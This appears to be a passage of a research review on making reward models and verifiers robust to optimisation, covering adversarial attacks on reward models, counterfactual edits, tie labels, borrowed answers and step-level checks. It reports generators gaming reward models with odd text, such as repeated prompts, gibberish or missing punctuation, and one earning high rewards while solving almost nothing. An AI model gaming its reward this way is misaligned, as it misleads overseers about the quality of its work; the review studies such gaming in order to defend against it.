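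The automatic labels seem to have been mostly right. In between 79% and 100% of the team's sampled attacks on three leading reward models, human judges preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower.

The retrained reward model also held up better in ordinary reinforcement learning. The generator kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a normal reward model. Unlike the attack that produced the training data, this training only maximised reward and didn't seek disagreement with a second reward model, so the benefit extended beyond that attack. However, other models judged the quality of the responses, and they can be fooled too. In a simulated version of the experiment, the generator's peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay the decline in quality.

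Accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't suffer. The score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained generator worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high. For the first kind, a generator trained on human preferences proposes likely next words, and the method favours those that lower the reward model's score. For the second, a generator trained on reversed preferences proposes the words, and the method favours those that raise the score. The developer assumes that everything from the first generator is good and everything from the second is bad. This saves labelling, but the reward model could learn to score responses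 by which generator wrote them rather than by their quality.

These examples added about 10% to the training data. The team then tested the reward models on responses with added length, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for the retrained models than for the original ones, although the retrained models did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops are about three and nine pairs out of the 512 test pairs in each dataset, and could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their models resist rewording in general.

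### Persuasive errors or odd text?

In the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found, one reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. These responses look nothing like the $80 jacket answer. They wouldn't persuade a person, and they seldom fooled the other reward models.

The method selects for this kind of failure, because it keeps only responses that the second reward model scores low. If both reward models score "the changes cancel" highly, it never enters the training data. The automatic labels also depend on the text being unusual. In the simulated experiment, disagreement between two reward models predicted low quality well among the attacks (a correlation of −0.70) but hardly at all among ordinary responses (−0.05). To label a plausible mistake, the developer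 would need an answer key or some other check.

The reward models therefore probably learned to give odd text lower scores. This is useful, since reinforcement learning often produces odd text, but it is weak evidence that the models can find a flaw in a normal-looking argument. Pathmanathan and Huang's examples should read more naturally, because their method chooses among likely words. But they used data about helpful and harmless behaviour, their robustness tests altered the surface of the responses, and they didn't test whether the reward models got better at noticing faulty reasoning. Unlike the one-sided attacks, their examples include good responses with low scores, which give the reward model a reason not to reject everything unusual.

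### When the judge believes the mistake

Optimisation can also find errors the judge would make itself. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a search for highly rated programs found one that mishandled touching intervals. An expensive frontier model praised the program, but the search failed against a smaller, cheaper model. When the models tried the task themselves, the frontier model solved it once in three attempts, while the smaller one solved it every time. The frontier model's own solutions contained versions of the same bug.

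Three attempts are very little evidence, but the explanation is plausible and consistent with the cases in which verifiers repeated a proof's faulty reasoning. A generator doesn't have to disguise such an error, and a developer can't fix this by correcting how the verifier responds to style. But the developer can easily check for the problem by having the verifier solve a sample of the tasks before using it as a judge.

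The best evidence so far that verifiers can resist optimisation by doing more than resisting odd text comes from Kirchner and colleagues' game on grade-school maths. New attackers generally took longer to fool verifiers trained later in the game.

How hard a developer optimises against the verifier also affects the result. In Zhang's main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained for 400 steps on programming tasks, with a weak set of tests as the verifier. The tests overstated its success by about 8 points, and nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs that were actually wrong. Yet the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and on new tasks the generator did almost as well as one trained with stricter tests. It was rewarded for mistakes it already made but didn't learn to make more of them. By contrast, the small generator in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment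 learned to earn high rewards from a process reward model while solving almost nothing.

A verifier can therefore hold up through a short training run because the generator never found its weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues compared their trained attacker with an ordinary generator trained to maximise the reward for three times as long as was useful. Human judges found that the ordinary generator fooled the three leading reward models in 18% to 24% of cases, while the attacker fooled them in 79% to 100%.

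## Which ways of building the data teach the flaw itself?

Developers want training data in which only the flaw predicts the label, so that a generator has no superficial cues to exploit. Each common remedy removes some of these cues and leaves others.

| Remedy | False cue it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits that turn a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right | Everything the two versions share, including tone and author | Making and checking each edit |
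| Ties between equally good answers in different styles | A preference for or against a style | Rewrites may change the content |
| Answers borrowed from other questions | Features that have nothing to do with the question | Mostly computing time |
| Labels for the first wrong step, or written reasons | Some verdicts that are right for the wrong reason | Expert labels and longer outputs |

### Small edits that flip the label

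Matched pairs of this kind go back to work on simpler classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing no more than they had to. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The crowdworkers kept such words in the edited reviews, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted either.

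The table shows how a language model, BERT, did after training on about 3,400 reviews, either all ordinary or half ordinary and half edited.

| Test | Ordinary reviews only | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The edits lowered accuracy slightly on familiar text and improved it on unfamiliar text. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study, which included a second task, cost $10,778.

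Editing also left traces that let BERT distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This did no harm because the crowdworkers edited in both directions, so an edited review was as likely to be positive as negative. A developer who only inserts errors into correct solutions loses that protection, since every edited solution is then wrong. Repairing wrong solutions as well restores the balance. The best evidence so far that repairs help a verifier comes from Kong and colleagues, whose repaired proofs more than halved their verifier's rejections of valid proofs.

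Later studies found that such edits often fail to help. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested them on natural language inference. Adding edited examples improved generalisation, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples improved it just as much. The edits could also make models less robust on cases designed to be hard.

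Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest why a model trained on edited sentences may miss other kinds of error. Suppose a text describes two children eating pizza, and an editor makes a true sentence about them false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The label flips but the number of children stays the same, so the number looks irrelevant. A model trained on many such edits may miss the error when a sentence says "three children".

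They tested this by training models on one kind of edit at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0%, while the model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when they mixed in more kinds of edit while keeping the training set the same size. They also found that the crowdworkers' edits had strengthened two familiar cues that give away the label, negation words and words shared between the two sentences.

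Matched pairs can remove style as a cue and still teach a verifier too narrow a skill. If every edit to the jacket solution makes it apply a percentage to the wrong price, the verifier may learn to check only for that error. CriticGPT's skill narrowed in the same way when its contractors kept inserting similar bugs.

Tiny edits may be part of the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts more freely, so that the new version read naturally and only resembled the original. Training on these looser rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. But a freer rewrite changes more than the label requires, which creates more false cues that a verifier could learn. A developer could reasonably use tight edits to isolate the flaw and looser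 ones for variety.

### Correcting a bias without reversing it

Matched pairs leave a verifier's existing bias unchanged. To reduce a preference for some style, a developer can add wrong answers written in that style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this on reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people which version they preferred. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

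The team then took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the worse one. They trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Before this training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less than people did. In every added pair, the worse response had the feature, so the training could only lower the models' preference for it. With 100 human-judged comparisons per feature, the two increases could be chance, but they occurred for exactly the two features that the models hadn't favored too much. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have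 missed the overcorrection. The obvious remedy is to add the feature to some of the better responses too, but the team didn't test this.

A tie label corrects the bias in either direction. For two answers of equal merit, the loss is

−½[log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)],

which is lowest when the gap between their scores is zero. In the two-weight model, a tie between the assured and the hesitant $75 answers pushes the style weight b by ½ − σ(b). If b is 1, the push is −0.23, and if b is −2, it is +0.38. The push disappears when b reaches zero, so a tie reduces both trust in assurance and distrust of it without overshooting.

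It is hard to make two answers that differ only in style, because rewriting an answer can change its content. Two methods avoid this by changing the question instead of the answer.

### Borrowing answers from other questions

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons that include responses to other, randomly chosen questions. In these comparisons, any response to the actual question beats a response to another one, and two responses to other questions tie. A response that won its original comparison therefore loses when it is used with a different question. The longer response was preferred in about 60% of the original pairs, and the additions made length much less informative. The team kept only the added comparisons that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong. These expanded the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million without rewriting any responses.

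They also planted an artifact in the data to test whether the method would remove it. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before a tenth of the preferred training responses, then added the same phrase to random candidates in best-of-n selection. The ordinary reward model selected candidates with the phrase more often than the reward model trained on the expanded data did.

However, the new labels teach relevance rather than correctness. They rank the confident $80 jacket answer above a perfect answer to a question about trains. Liu and colleagues assume that even the worse of the two original responses is acceptable. That is reasonable for chat, but not when the response is a wrong solution. Their reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, while its score on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that superficial cues are less of a problem in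 maths and code to begin with. Rewarding relevant but wrong solutions may also have contributed to the drop.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties with edits to the content. Its method, Crome, has a language model name five qualities that matter for a response, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite responses to make one quality better or worse. For the ties, Crome pairs two responses with an unrelated question, so both are useless as answers. The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, all built on the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same preference data. The last column gives accuracy after changes that should leave the ranking alone, such as paraphrasing or odd punctuation.

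| Training | RewardBench | Reasoning questions | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

RRM improved the reasoning score here, so the drop that Liu and colleagues saw isn't inevitable. These reward models take two responses together as input. When Bradley-Terry models scored each response separately, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank to 2 points, and RRM did better on the harder chat questions.

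The ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) is more informative about style. Srivastava and colleagues trained one version on the content edits alone and four others that added different kinds of tie. All four beat the version without ties on both benchmarks. Ties made with an unrelated question did best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the worse response until its content matched the better one's did best on altered inputs. So it helped to show the reward model what doesn't matter, in addition to what does.

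Crome takes more compute than RRM because it needs several model calls for each original pair, and the final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. When a weaker open model wrote the edits, Crome's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on altered inputs. Both methods train reward models on general preferences, so their results are stronger evidence of reduced reliance on superficial features than of better detection of subtle errors.

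### Labels that locate the flaw

Labels for single steps leave less room for false cues than one label for the whole answer. Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K, then filtered them in two ways to select training data. One filter kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human labels. The other required only that the last verdict agreed with the final answer. The first filter left 65,000 checks and the second 128,000, but the smaller set produced a much better verifier for guiding a generator's search. The looser filter lets through checks that reach the right conclusion but mark the wrong step as the error.

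This kind of training needs few labels if the starting model can already reason. A verifier trained on just 1,000 written checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, beat a score-only verifier trained on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Although it had trained only on mathematics, it also led in best-of-n selection by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming. A verifier that had only learned what bad maths solutions look like would be unlikely to keep its lead in those subjects.

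It is harder to establish whether the written reasoning produces the verdict. In one example, the verifier checks a solution's claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. It works out that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, which is the check a person would make. But it could have reached the verdict some other way and written a plausible justification. Unlike Kong and colleagues' reward, the filter compared only verdicts, not the reasons for them, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may have remained. They also noticed that after calling one step wrong, the verifier was more likely to reject later ones. This may sometimes be justified, because later steps can depend on the mistake, but the verifier could also be rejecting sound steps because it had rejected an earlier one.

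Some evidence suggests that the verifier's written reasoning affects its verdicts. Prompting the verifier to recheck its verdicts improved its accuracy, and on 200 hard problems it eventually led the score-only verifier by 15 points. Its advantage in best-of-n selection was also greatest on harder problems. If the verifier had already reached its verdict before writing the reasoning, more reasoning shouldn't help. However, extra text also gives the model more computation, regardless of its content. A more direct test would change the written check, for instance by making it count only two new faces, and see whether the verdict changes.

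### Plausible mistakes as training data for solvers

None of these remedies shows whether the mistakes have to be persuasive. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) compared persuasive and ordinary mistakes as training data for models that solve problems. They first trained a reward model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a generator to fool it. A well-formatted wrong solution earned 1 point plus bonuses for a high score from the reward model and for coherent reasoning. A right solution earned only the coherence bonus, and a badly formatted solution earned −1.

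In one example, the generator's wrong solution scored 3.34, slightly above a correct solution at 3.21, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. The generator's mistakes mostly involved false facts or misapplied theorems, whereas ordinary mistakes were more often logical errors.

The team used these solutions as the rejected half of each pair in direct preference optimisation, which trains a solver to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The preferred half came from the solver's own right answers. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for solvers that had already been through reinforcement learning. (The averages are recalculated here from the individual scores, because the paper divides their sum by eight.)

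| Solver | No further training | Ordinary mistakes | Plausible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible mistakes worked better than ordinary ones for all three solvers, but they added only 0.3 to 0.6 points to what reinforcement learning had achieved. The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 2.03%. The largest Qwen solver's whole gain came from a 4.8-point rise on a science quiz.

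A second experiment tested parts of the method on a Qwen solver without reinforcement learning. Training with the full method raised the solver's average on five maths benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the bonus for fooling the reward model, the average was 32.3, so persuasiveness seems to have mattered. When the "mistakes" could include right answers, the average was 27.0, which shows how much damage mislabelled hard negatives can do.

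For verifiers this is indirect evidence. All the rejected solutions came from one model and all the preferred ones from another, so knowing which model wrote a solution was enough to label it. A solver loses little by learning to avoid another model's habits, but a verifier that learned to recognise those habits could label the solutions without finding the errors. Di and colleagues didn't retrain their reward model on the new mistakes, so their work doesn't show whether it could learn to catch them.

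### A balanced set for the jacket

Combining the remedies for the jacket problem gives a training set like this one.

| Item | Label | False cue it counters |
|---|---|---|
| The assured and the hesitant $75 answers | Both right, and tied | Tone |
| The same two answers, edited to say "25% of $80, which is $20" and to end at $80 | Both wrong at that step, and tied | Anything the edited and original versions share |
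| The assured and the hesitant answers that say the changes cancel | Both wrong where they cancel the changes, and tied | "Only edited answers are wrong" |
| A repaired version: "The percentages are equal, but the second applies to $60, so the rise is $15. The jacket costs $75." | Right | "Edited answers are wrong" |
| An answer to a new question, with a $20 cut and a $20 rise: "The changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The jacket costs $80." | Right | The phrase "equal and opposite", and the number 80 |
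| Answers with other flaws, such as taking 25% of $60 to be $12, or stopping at $60 | Wrong at that step | Checking for only one kind of flaw |
| A "Final price:" line on a random half of all the answers | No change | The tell |

The new question is easy to overlook, but without it a verifier could reject every answer that says two changes cancel, even on problems where they do.

Several writers should each supply both right and wrong answers, so that authorship doesn't predict the label. Writing every combination of style features quickly multiplies the work, since five two-way features give 32 versions of each answer. A developer can instead set each feature by a coin flip, regardless of the label. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, the share that sounds assured will typically differ between the two groups by about 2 percentage points. Coin flips can balance only the features the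 developer thought of, so the set should also include unedited answers from real generators. None of the studies above trained a verifier on all of these items together.

### When style is evidence

A balanced set teaches a verifier to ignore tone, but sometimes tone is informative. If an answer states an obscure fact that the verifier can't look up, the writer's hesitation may be the best available evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues accept a similar point about preferences, since their ideal reward model favours a feature as often as people do, which needn't be half the time. In their training data, when only one of two responses used a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time.

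Developers can keep this evidence without mixing it into the verifier's judgement of the content. In the natural set of jacket answers from earlier, 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones were assured, so an assured tone doubles the odds that an answer is right. A hesitant tone divides the odds by three. Suppose a verifier checks only the content and ends up at 50%. Adding the tone moves the estimate to 67% for an assured answer and 25% for a hesitant one. If the verifier has found a clear flaw and puts the chance that the answer is right at 1%, an assured tone raises it only to 2%. Tone then matters mainly where checking fails. (The calculation assumes that, among right answers and among wrong ones, tone is unrelated to how the content looks to the verifier.)

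The developer has to measure these odds separately for each generator and subject. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* found almost no relationship between how assertive a model sounded and how certain it was, and the adjustment for such a model should be close to zero. The adjustment also shouldn't be part of a reinforcement learning reward, because a generator rewarded for sounding assured will soon sound assured about everything, and its tone will then give no information about which answers are right.
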